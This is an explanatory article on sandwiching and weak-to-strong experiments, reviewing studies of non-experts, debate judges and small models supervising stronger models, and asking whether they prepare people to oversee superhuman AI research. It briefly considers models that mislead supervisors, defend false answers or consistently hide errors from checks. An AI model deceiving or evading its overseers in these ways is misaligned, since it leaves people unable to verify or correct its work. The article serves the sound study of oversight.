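# Do weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments prepare people to supervise superhuman research?

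## What are sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments, and what might they be practice for?

Since the early 2020s, researchers have used sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise a model that outperforms them at some task but falls short of experts, who then grade the result. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small AI model usually takes the place of the human supervisor. Researchers train a larger model on the small model's labels and measure how far the larger model outperforms the small one. Both designs imitate a situation in which the supervisor cannot reliably tell whether the work is good.

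### Why supervision might fail, and why that is hard to study

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to steer a language model. People compare several answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The result depends on the raters' judgment. If they tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns the same preference and the assistant learns to answer accordingly.

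Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human rater could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. In Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who then co-led the OpenAI team working on the problem, described the same difficulty for research. If AI systems did the work of millions of researchers, people could not look at all of it, and they would miss important bugs in the part they did look at.

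This failure is hard to study in advance. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes special help for judges as "often both unnecessary and cumbersome" on tasks that people can already judge. But if nobody can tell whether the model's answers are right, the experimenter can't tell whether the supervision worked. According to Burns and colleagues, most earlier alignment research either tackled the central problem in theory and on toy problems, or studied people supervising ordinary models and so did not address it.

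Sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments both get around this in the same way. The experimenter picks a task with known correct answers (the ground truth) and hides them from the supervisor, but can still use them to grade the result.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the proposal in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra started from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. It had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it tended to continue a prompt the way a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who understood less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know when they had got it.

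Cotra wanted tasks like giving health advice, which the post calls "fuzzy", because no simple formula can score them. Go is different because winning and losing supply an exact training signal. AlphaGo Zero plays better than any human and probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but nobody needs to judge those moves to train it.

The experiment places the model between two groups of people, one less capable than it at the task and one more capable. Researchers first train a version of the model on demonstrations and feedback from the experts, which sets the standard to reach. Then they look for a way for the less capable group to get the model to perform as well. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program train a model to write short functions. In another, people who know very little economics or physics train it to answer long questions in those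 subjects. In a third, people who are fluent in only one of English and French, perhaps with a dictionary, train a translator. The non-experts may use other models to explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, split a problem among many people, and have the model explain its reasons in simpler language.

Participants may not get help from the experts. A commenter under the post argued that the design is interesting only if the experts, and any data from them, stay out of the training entirely. Cotra agreed and said the post should have emphasised this more. Bowman and colleagues, who ran the first experiment modelled on the proposal, barred participants from using any input from experts, including anything experts had already written. Non-clinicians trying to get sound medical advice from a model therefore could not consult a doctor or open a medical journal.

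Bowman and colleagues also described a full programme of such experiments, made up of two nested loops. The inner loop starts with the non-experts, who work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then examine it and compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision, which shows whether the non-experts' confidence was justified. In the outer loop, researchers revise the technique based on the result, and the non-experts try again. The programme succeeds when it produces a technique that lets non-experts get the inner loop right on the first attempt, across a wide range of tasks, without experts checking the result.

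Their own experiment was simpler. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and the answer keys of two multiple-choice tests replaced the experts. People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone. Later work has kept the basic design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) has users without software expertise supervise a model that drafts product requirements, and measures an oversight method by the gap between non-expert and expert supervision.

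### Three training runs

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI removed the human supervisor. Their design needs a strong model, a weak model and a task with known answers. It has three rounds of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a particular task).

1. Researchers fine-tune the small model on correct answers. It becomes the weak supervisor. They then have it label a fresh set of examples, and some of those labels are wrong.
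2. They fine-tune the large model on the weak supervisor's labels, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do at this task if its teacher never erred.

All three then take the same test, which the experimenter marks against the ground truth.

It is not obvious that the student should ever beat its supervisor, because training pushes it to reproduce the supervisor's labels. With unlimited data, a student that simply fitted those labels would copy the supervisor perfectly, errors included. The student might still do better because it is a large model that can draw on what it learned in earlier training. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably also has some internal representation of whether code does what a user asked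 for. If so, the labels only need to indicate which task is wanted, and roughly correct labels might be enough for that. Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student outperforms its supervisor, which happened in nearly all their tests, though by very different margins.

To put the margin on a common scale, they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − supervisor)

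Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the strong ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

PGR is a ratio, and it conceals how often the student is wrong. The invented figures below all give the same PGR.

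| Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR | Student's errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 98% | 0.5 | 60 |
| 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.5 | 250 |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 0.5 | 400 |

Rearranging the formula shows where the difference comes from:

student's error rate = ceiling's error rate + (1 − PGR) × (strong ceiling − supervisor)

In the middle row that is 10% plus half of 30%, or 25%. PGR affects only the last part of that sum. With a ceiling of 70%, even a perfect PGR of 1 leaves three answers in ten wrong, which might be tolerable in a film recommender but would be alarming in a test for dangerous code. The ratio also becomes unstable when the two models' scores are close. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, a one-point error in measuring the student's score shifts the PGR by 0.5. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which reports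 a later study using the same measure, gives the substantial gap between its weak and strong models as one reason for choosing that pair.

Another limitation, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge, is that the strong ceiling requires correct answers. For a task that people cannot evaluate, there are none to train on, so nobody could compute a PGR in the situation the experiment imitates.

The advantage of the weak-to-strong design is that researchers can test ideas quickly, because it involves no human participants and works with any pair of models on any task that has an answer key. Researchers still use it. For example, *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor of which weak labels to trust and gives the strong model only those labels, on the premise that models already approach and sometimes surpass human performance on complex tasks.

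### Better supervision, or more from poor supervision

The two designs developed alongside two different strategies. Scalable oversight tries to improve the supervision, usually by giving the human judge AI help. (Some papers, including Bowman and colleagues', also use the phrase for the whole problem.) The other strategy works with poor supervision and tries to get the student model to learn the right thing from it anyway. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes the aim of oversight as making the overseer stronger than the system it oversees, so that training returns to the ordinary case of a labeller more capable than the learner.

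A person marking a thousand computer functions as correct or faulty might get 60% of them right. An oversight method would improve the marks before any training begins. For instance, a second model could point out suspected bugs, helping the person get 80% right. A generalization method would leave the marks at 60% and change the training. Burns and colleagues changed it by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student model for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradict the label.

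The two approaches can be combined. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike suggests having people compare answers with AI assistance, then using the best generalization technique to train a strong reward model on those comparisons. Leike is warier of relying on generalization alone. On a task that nobody can evaluate, this requires what the post calls a "leap of faith", because all the evidence that generalization works comes from other tasks.

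Either kind of experiment can be used to test oversight or generalization. Radhakrishnan argues that researchers should test both strategies in the same way. They should hide the ground truth for some domain, get the best performance they can by any other means, and then compare the results. A weaker model can also replace the human in a sandwiching experiment, which makes the two designs very similar. Bowman named this arrangement in *Artificial sandwiching*. Researchers have kept the designs separate for practical reasons. Oversight methods need a supervisor that can at least follow instructions and weigh an argument, while generalization is most interesting when the supervisor is much weaker than the model. The weakest supervisors that Burns and colleagues used, at about the level of the 2019 model GPT-2, could not have taken part in a debate.

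### Two senses of rehearsal

Cotra argued that researchers should use sandwiching to "practice the thing we eventually want to be good at". This practice can test a method or train the people who will have to use it. Engineers test a model wing in a wind tunnel to learn about the wing, but the data doesn't teach pilots to fly, so pilots spend hours practicing in a simulator.

As a test of methods, an experiment is good practice if the methods that work in it still work when the supervised system is superhuman. Cotra suggests that techniques that help less capable people match more capable ones "stand a good chance of just continuing to work" after models have overtaken everyone, provided that the experts' knowledge hasn't leaked into the tools and similar tools have worked in several domains. Evidence against this would be a difference between the experiment and reality that makes a method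 look better than it is. Burns and colleagues name one possible difference, which is that small models' mistakes may not resemble people's.

Whether these experiments train people is a separate question. Evidence that they do would have to show that people who have run or taken part in them are better afterwards at judging work that exceeds their own abilities. Cotra expected the work to build practical know-how, such as how to select and train human judges and how to put questions to them. In a sandwiching experiment, however, the participants do the judging, and they are often paid workers with no part in AI research. In the three-run design, no person judges the student's answers. The researchers choose tasks, adjust methods and interpret scores, all with access to the correct answers. Burns and colleagues report that they checked results against the ground truth many times while refining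 their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks. An experiment could therefore be an excellent test of a method without giving anyone practice at judging, and a team could learn a lot from finding out why a method failed.

### What a supervisor of AI research has to judge

People already do part of the job that these experiments might be practice for. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. They also cite Anthropic's figure that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, which means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. They found no documented case of a leading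 lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. In their view, the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. Sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments imitate the difficulty but not the volume, because a participant with a hundred test questions does not face a backlog of ten thousand experiments.

Supervising research starts with choosing questions. In the 2023 interview, Leike separated the engineering side of alignment work (writing experiments, running them and looking at the results) from deciding which experiments are worth running and what to do next. Leike expected AI to become good at the engineering first, and said that experts disagree a great deal about which directions are most promising.

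Then someone has to check the experiments. Much of this is a crisp task, meaning one with clear criteria for success, such as whether the code runs the comparison described in the write-up. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that apparently crisp work involves many small judgement calls. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present what it found. A reviewer who sees only the final score in effect accepts all of those decisions.

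Deciding what the results show is harder still. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, treat this as the main burden on human supervisors in the early stages of automation. People must judge whether a finding will hold outside the conditions of the experiment, and whether a method has improved what matters or only the measured score. They must also judge whether the evidence as a whole is enough to call a system safe. That last judgement depends on how the pieces of evidence are related, because ten evaluations that share one mistaken assumption about what deception looks like provide much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. These are fuzzy tasks, on which competent experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues argue that many are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

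In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, for example, Claude devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect benchmark score it closed, which is similar to PGR. The average for deception was 85%. Reading that number takes no special skill, but a supervisor must also assess the reservations Anthropic lists with it: some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in the world.

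## What happens when non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do?

Bowman and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and QuALITY, in their 2022 experiment. MMLU draws on practice papers for school, university and professional exams, and many of its questions need specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. An educated adult can answer its questions after 15 to 30 minutes of reading, but participants had only five minutes, so they depended on an assistant that was given the whole story.

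The assistant was a chat model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful, and it made frequent mistakes. Asked directly, it got 57.2% of questions right on MMLU and 59.2% on QuALITY. Those scores rose to about 66% and 67% when the model wrote out its reasoning twenty times and the researchers kept the attempt that its reward model scored highest.

A data-labelling company supplied ten participants, five for MMLU and five for QuALITY. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. In each group, one person working alone scored far higher than the other four (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and also outscored the model. The researchers excluded both because a sandwiching experiment needs participants who know less than the model. That is a fair reason, but it means each result is based on only four people. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that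 excluding them also makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant doesn't help.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant scored about ten points higher than the model alone on both MMLU and QuALITY, but well below the experts. In their notes, they described doing something that looks like supervision. On MMLU, they asked for specific facts before asking the whole question, so that a wrong answer from the model would not bias them. They also cleared the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

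The assistant also raised people's average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. On the 84 questions where the pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the group got only 81% right. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system would. Bowman and colleagues provided this feedback so that participants could learn which strategies worked, but they list it among the reasons not to rely on the method for more capable systems.

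### Catching mistakes, or just knowing the answer

Four years later, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts. On MMLU, longer conversations led to right answers less often than short ones, though they should have done at least as well if cross-examining the model was what helped. Participants averaged 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they did not consult the model at all. Those who cleared the conversation and started again were also less likely to be right. The same patterns appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

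Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. The transcripts aren't enough to tell whether this is right, because people presumably talk longer about questions they find hard, which would produce the same pattern even if the cross-examination was helping.

Still, the strategy can raise scores a lot. Suppose a person is sure of the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, and is right about all of them. On the other 40, the person accepts the model's answers, which are right 75% of the time. Together they get 60 + 30 = 90 correct. The model alone would have scored 75, if it is equally accurate on both groups of questions. The pair gains 15 points even though the person hasn't caught any errors by examining the model's answers.

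Now suppose the person knows only 5 answers in 100. The same strategy gives 5 + 71.25, or about 76%, barely better than the model alone. The general rule is:

gain over the model = share of answers the person knows × the model's error rate on those questions

| Person knows | Model is right | Pair scores | Gain over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| 60% | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
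| 5% | 75% | 76.25% | 1.25 points |
| 5% | 95% | 95.25% | 0.25 points |

The gain shrinks as the questions get harder for the person and as the model improves. If the model already knows everything the person knows, the gain is zero. With a superhuman system, both effects would push the gain towards zero, so a result that depends on this strategy is very little evidence about how well people could supervise one.

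Participants could have reached the published MMLU score without any skill at catching the model's errors. Suppose they either knew an answer or picked one of the four options at random. To score 57.2% alone, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. If they accepted the model's direct answer on everything else, and it was right 57.2% of the time on those questions too, they would score about 76%, close to the actual 75.4%. This estimate is rough, because people half-know some answers and the model was probably weaker on questions that people also found hard.

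The explanation doesn't work for QuALITY, where the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy. Participants couldn't have known the plot of an unfamiliar story in advance, but they had the text and could check a quotation in seconds.

### People who could not answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which the shortcut would not help much. They chose two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. The model answered 75% of them correctly, so anyone who always agreed with it would score 75%.

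In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They could question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, as much as they liked but could use no other source. Their instructions included the tricks that Bowman's participants had recommended. Before talking to the model, they were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Afterwards they were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. A second group, who first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. On average, people would have done at least as well by always agreeing with the model.

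The participants were still of some use as supervisors. Each of the 192 had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, examines those 72 conversations. In 20, the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer. In 40, about a fifth of the 192, the person had drawn out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. Those 40 are the closest thing to real oversight in either study. People who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

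Recchia and colleagues doubt that the successful technique, looking for contradictions, would keep working. It works on a muddled model but would fail against one that held a consistent false belief or competently hid something.

Participants had much better conditions in the second experiment. The researchers hired 106 freelancers who had already done well on a trial version and paid them \$17.50 a question. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they recorded a first guess, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

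The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, a difference chance could easily explain. At twenty minutes a question, the two groups together spent about 1,700 hours checking, and they did no better than if they had accepted every answer without reading it. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the two groups. With so few people, those scores may be luck, but they show that the information could be found.

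Research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases than when it was right, so the research had some value. Several participants said they had looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and taken this as confirmation. One leaned towards the model's answer on a legal question because "more often than not, AI is correct". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. They offered later participants a \$15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not remove the bias.

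Specialists reviewed the suggestions of things to look up for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tried, and that expert judges might be less prone to the bias. A researcher checking an AI's experiment would know more about the subject than a freelancer knows about Lojban, but would also start out believing that the system is usually right.

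### Judging an argument between two experts

In debate, a more ambitious method, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and attack each other's claims, and a person who knows less than either copy decides which is right. Researchers hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. In a related method, critique, a model points out faults in a single answer. Bowman and colleagues noted that their findings echoed 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues on model-written critiques for human evaluators.

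Debate did not look promising at first. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies from 2022 in which one or two turns of debate failed to help people answer hard reading questions. The first clear success came with *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which describes its experiment as a variant of sandwiching. The experiment used QuALITY stories, but this time only the debaters could see the story, not the judge. The debaters were people, mostly members of New York University's debating team, and they could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine.

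Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who is assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges of human debates were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time for debate and 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 argued poorly, repeated quotations, and defended false answers so badly that judges often recognized them as false.

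Khan and colleagues improved the debates by having GPT-4-Turbo write sixteen versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Their 21 human judges, again without access to the stories, answered 88% of questions correctly with debate and 78% with consultancy. People with no expert help answered 60% correctly.

| Study | Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
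| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |

Khan and colleagues also found, using models as judges, that as the arguers became more persuasive, the judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. This matters more than the ten-point gain because it is evidence about whether judges' accuracy will rise or fall as models improve. Letting the human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

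These are old models now. A newer study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used claims about COVID-19, on which judges already have opinions, instead of fiction. It recruited some people who accepted the scientific consensus and some who were sceptical of it, and collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate produced more accurate judgements in both groups. Among people with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did, a side effect like the one Recchia and colleagues observed.

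How impressive these gains are depends on the comparison. Consultancy in the studies by Michael and Khan is a deliberately harsh baseline, because a judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right only half the time. Ordinary models are right more often than that. When Khan and colleagues gave a language model the full story and asked it for the answer, it got 92.5%, which is higher than any of their human judges' averages. People would therefore have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's answers instead of judging debates.

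Debate is meant for cases where complete trust in the model would be a mistake, so its benefit should appear on questions the model gets wrong, compared with a model that argues for its own answer. According to Recchia and colleagues, no published experiment with human judges and a leading model had shown an oversight method beating that baseline.

The verified quotations also matter because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could otherwise make up a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. They also note that their experts had more information than the judges but did not necessarily reason any better. A reviewer of AI research can often demand evidence too, such as the raw data or a rerun of the code, but it is harder to use such evidence to settle whether the experiment was the right one to run.

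### The business owner and the lawyer

Sceptics of sandwiching have argued that its results are predictable, because similar arrangements are common at work. A business owner who wants a contract knows what the business needs but not the law, while the lawyer knows the law but not the business. Together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who also knew the law would write. Product designers who can't program have the same trouble working with engineers. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but nobody has found a general solution.

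The results so far partly support this view. With the assistant, Bowman's participants closed about half of the gap between their own MMLU score and the expert estimate, and Recchia's closed none of the gap between the model and a perfect score. Khan's judges are the exception, as they came close to the 89% that people with access to the text had scored in earlier work, on a task where a short quotation could often settle the question.

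The analogy is weaker than it looks, though, because a lawyer won't write sixteen versions of an argument or forget the whole conversation so that the client can check for contradictions, whereas a model can do both. Other researchers replied that sandwiching is a way to find out which methods work and does not assume that the problem is easy, so a run of failures would be a useful result.

The business owner's difficulty also differs from the one these experiments measured, because the owner has to explain what a good contract would be for this particular business. A multiple-choice test fully specifies the task, and only the answer is missing. Cotra's examples, such as health advice, included both difficulties. The experiments run so far have tested only the difficulty of finding the answer, which is easier to score.

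### Replacing the people with a weaker model

Experiments with people are slow. Designing one and collecting enough answers usually takes weeks, and each question can take tens of minutes of concentrated work. Artificial sandwiching replaces the people with a weaker model. For example, a small model might judge a debate between two large ones, or a model that can read only a few pages might question one that has read the whole document. Researchers could then try a new method in hours, and on more kinds of task, since they only need tasks that the weaker model can't do alone.

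Using a weaker model in place of human judges means researchers don't learn how to recruit, instruct and work with people, or see the particular ways in which people and models misunderstand each other. Also, if the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one should always ask the stronger one for the answer and accept it. The deferral strategy is correct here, so the experiment would reward the weaker model for deferring instead of supervising. To avoid that, researchers have to give the stronger model some reason to mislead. Debate does this automatically, because one side must defend a false answer.

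Khan and colleagues tested the same methods with both model and human judges, which allows a direct check on whether models can stand in for people. Model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate and 54% with consultancy, while people reached 88% and 78%. Debate was better for both, but its advantage was 22 points with model judges and only 10 with people. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, with weak models as judges, in which arguments for both sides brought no consistent gain overall but did help when the stronger model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in their own human participants.

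Artificial sandwiching seems useful for quickly discarding bad methods and choosing which others to test with people, but it is a poor predictor of how well people will do with those methods.

### When no expert can beat the model

Every version of the design needs someone or something more reliable than the model to mark the results. In 2022 that was easy to find, because Bowman's model scored about 66% on MMLU, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. OpenAI's o1 model passed that estimate in 2024. The same year, it outscored PhD-level specialists on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Later models have improved further, and leading models no longer score between laypeople and experts on these two tests.

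An answer key can stay useful for a while after the model overtakes individual experts, because several specialists with plenty of time can produce better answers than any one of them would in an exam. But a more accurate model leaves fewer mistakes for participants to catch. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions, and each participant did about 16 hours of research. If the model were right 95% of the time, a participant working at the same pace would need about 80 hours and 240 questions to encounter 12 errors.

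Errors in the answer key also matter more as the model improves. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, how sound the official answers were, and the debaters rated about 13% of them as arguable or wrong. Errors on that scale are a minor problem when the model is right two-thirds of the time. But once the model is right more often than the key, a disagreement between them may well come from an error in the key, and the experimenter can no longer tell whether a supervisor who sided with the model was fooled or correct.

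Researchers can still create a gap artificially. They can use an older model, or they can hide the source text from the judge, as the debate studies did, which works however capable the model becomes. They can also choose problems whose answers a computer can check or whose outcome will be known later. These methods keep the marking reliable but make the experiment less like supervising superhuman research. An older model may not make the mistakes a superhuman one would, and a judge who can't see the text may still reason as well as the debaters. Problems that a computer can mark are also the ones that least need a human supervisor.

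## What happens when a small model supervises a larger one?

Burns and colleagues did not need to recruit participants, so they could test far wider gaps between supervisor and student than a sandwiching experiment can. They used GPT-4-family base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Training the largest, GPT-4 itself, took roughly ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

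Burns and colleagues set these models three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. They turned every question into a choice between two answers and balanced the datasets, so guessing would score 50%. The chess task used puzzles from the website Lichess, and the model had to name the best first move. In the preference task, the model was given a conversation with ChatGPT and two possible replies, and had to predict which reply a human rater had preferred. OpenAI used the same data to train ChatGPT's reward models, so this task is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants.

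| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
| Preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly flat |

For superhuman systems, the last column matters more than the middle one, because the gap between people and models will probably keep growing. Under the same supervisor, a larger student recovered more of the performance gap on the language tasks but less on chess. Someone who had tested only the language tasks would have expected the opposite of the chess result and been far too hopeful about preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

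PGR also doesn't account for how good the student was to begin with. In some chess pairings with very weak supervisors, the trained student solved fewer puzzles than the same model did with no puzzle training. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the trained student 45%, and the strong ceiling is 80%. The PGR would be 42% even if the untrained model already solved 50%, in which case the supervision made it worse.

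### Three ways to get more from the same labels

The largest improvement came from the confidence term mentioned earlier. Instead of training the student towards the supervisor's label alone, Burns and colleagues used a mixture of the label and the student's own opinion:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%, which is rounded up to 1. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 early in training. At that value, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, compared with 0.3 under plain training. A confident student can therefore keep a right answer that the supervisor marked wrong. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

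It made the results slightly worse when the student was small. It also relied on Burns and colleagues having balanced the datasets, which let them round the student's answers with a cutoff that counted exactly half of each batch as true. A reviewer screening code for sabotage would expect nearly all of it to be harmless, and would have to estimate the proportion from the same unreliable labels. The rounding is also impractical for tasks with many possible answers, such as writing a research plan.

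Bootstrapping helped on chess. Burns and colleagues had the smallest model label puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next size up, and so on through two intermediate sizes to the largest model. This kept the gap between supervisor and student small at each step, which is where chess students did well. The method follows an old idea in alignment, that people would align a slightly superhuman system and use it to help align the next. But in early tests bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on the preference task.

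Generative fine-tuning was the step that helped with preferences. Before giving the student any weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies the raters had preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a strong ceiling that had received the same extra training, but most of the gap remained. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, in which case the student was learning from better examples than its supervisor could have written.

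Burns and colleagues tried many other ideas with little success. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when only about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. Adding noise to the labels, limiting how far training could change the student, and having the student rephrase the questions made no real difference. In 2026, AI agents at Anthropic got a PGR of 97% in one weak-to-strong experiment, so better methods can improve on the 2023 results.

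### Choosing a method without the answers

Each of the three methods worked best on a different task. A supervisor with a new task and no answer key could train a student with each method, but would have no way to score the three students when they disagreed. Burns and colleagues could check the answers during their experiments. Holding back GPT-4 and some of the datasets was a sensible precaution against methods that work only on the data used to develop them, but it doesn't help a supervisor who has no answer key.

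Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between supervisor and student was large, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they picked up the supervisor's mistakes. Using the correct answers to choose when to stop added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks over training to the end. They call this "cheating" and don't count it as a method. Choosing by agreement with the weak labels, which a real supervisor could do, gained only about 5 of those 15 points.

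Later methods have also relied on knowing the correct answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, by Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), the weak model only had to criticise the strong model's answers, which the strong model then revised. One round of this raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model (Qwen is a family of open models from Alibaba) from 71.7% to 75.0% on 60 competition mathematics problems, a gain of two problems. In a second stage, they trained the strong model on the useful criticisms. They identified these by checking whether the revised answers were correct, and a supervisor who could do that would have much less need of a weak critic.

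### Replications with other models

The original models were private, so outside researchers had to repeat the work with open ones. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise a Llama 3 model from Meta with 8 billion. EleutherAI used 25 datasets, which included the original language datasets and a few more. On four, every model was nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. On each of the other 21, the student beat its supervisor.

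The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence term beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average effect was small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because EleutherAI estimates that its two models were at a scale where Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit. Training a fresh copy of the student on the trained student's labels gave no consistent gain, and neither did dropping the labels that looked most suspicious given the student's internal activations. EleutherAI concluded that even when a model generalizes as hoped, someone has to verify that it did, which requires a source of truth better than ordinary human supervision.

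*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the basic design with newer open models and found that the student gained more on tasks where its answers were less similar to its supervisor's.

Preferences remain the difficult case. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested one pair of Llama models and one pair of Qwen models on six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, which gave twelve comparisons. With plain training, the student beat its supervisor in nine of them, by between 0.5 and 4.9 percentage points, and did worse in the other three, all with Qwen. Adding the confidence term improved the results of plain training in six comparisons and worsened them in six. One gain of 0.8 points produced a PGR of about 1,000%, because the strong ceiling was barely higher than the supervisor's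 score.

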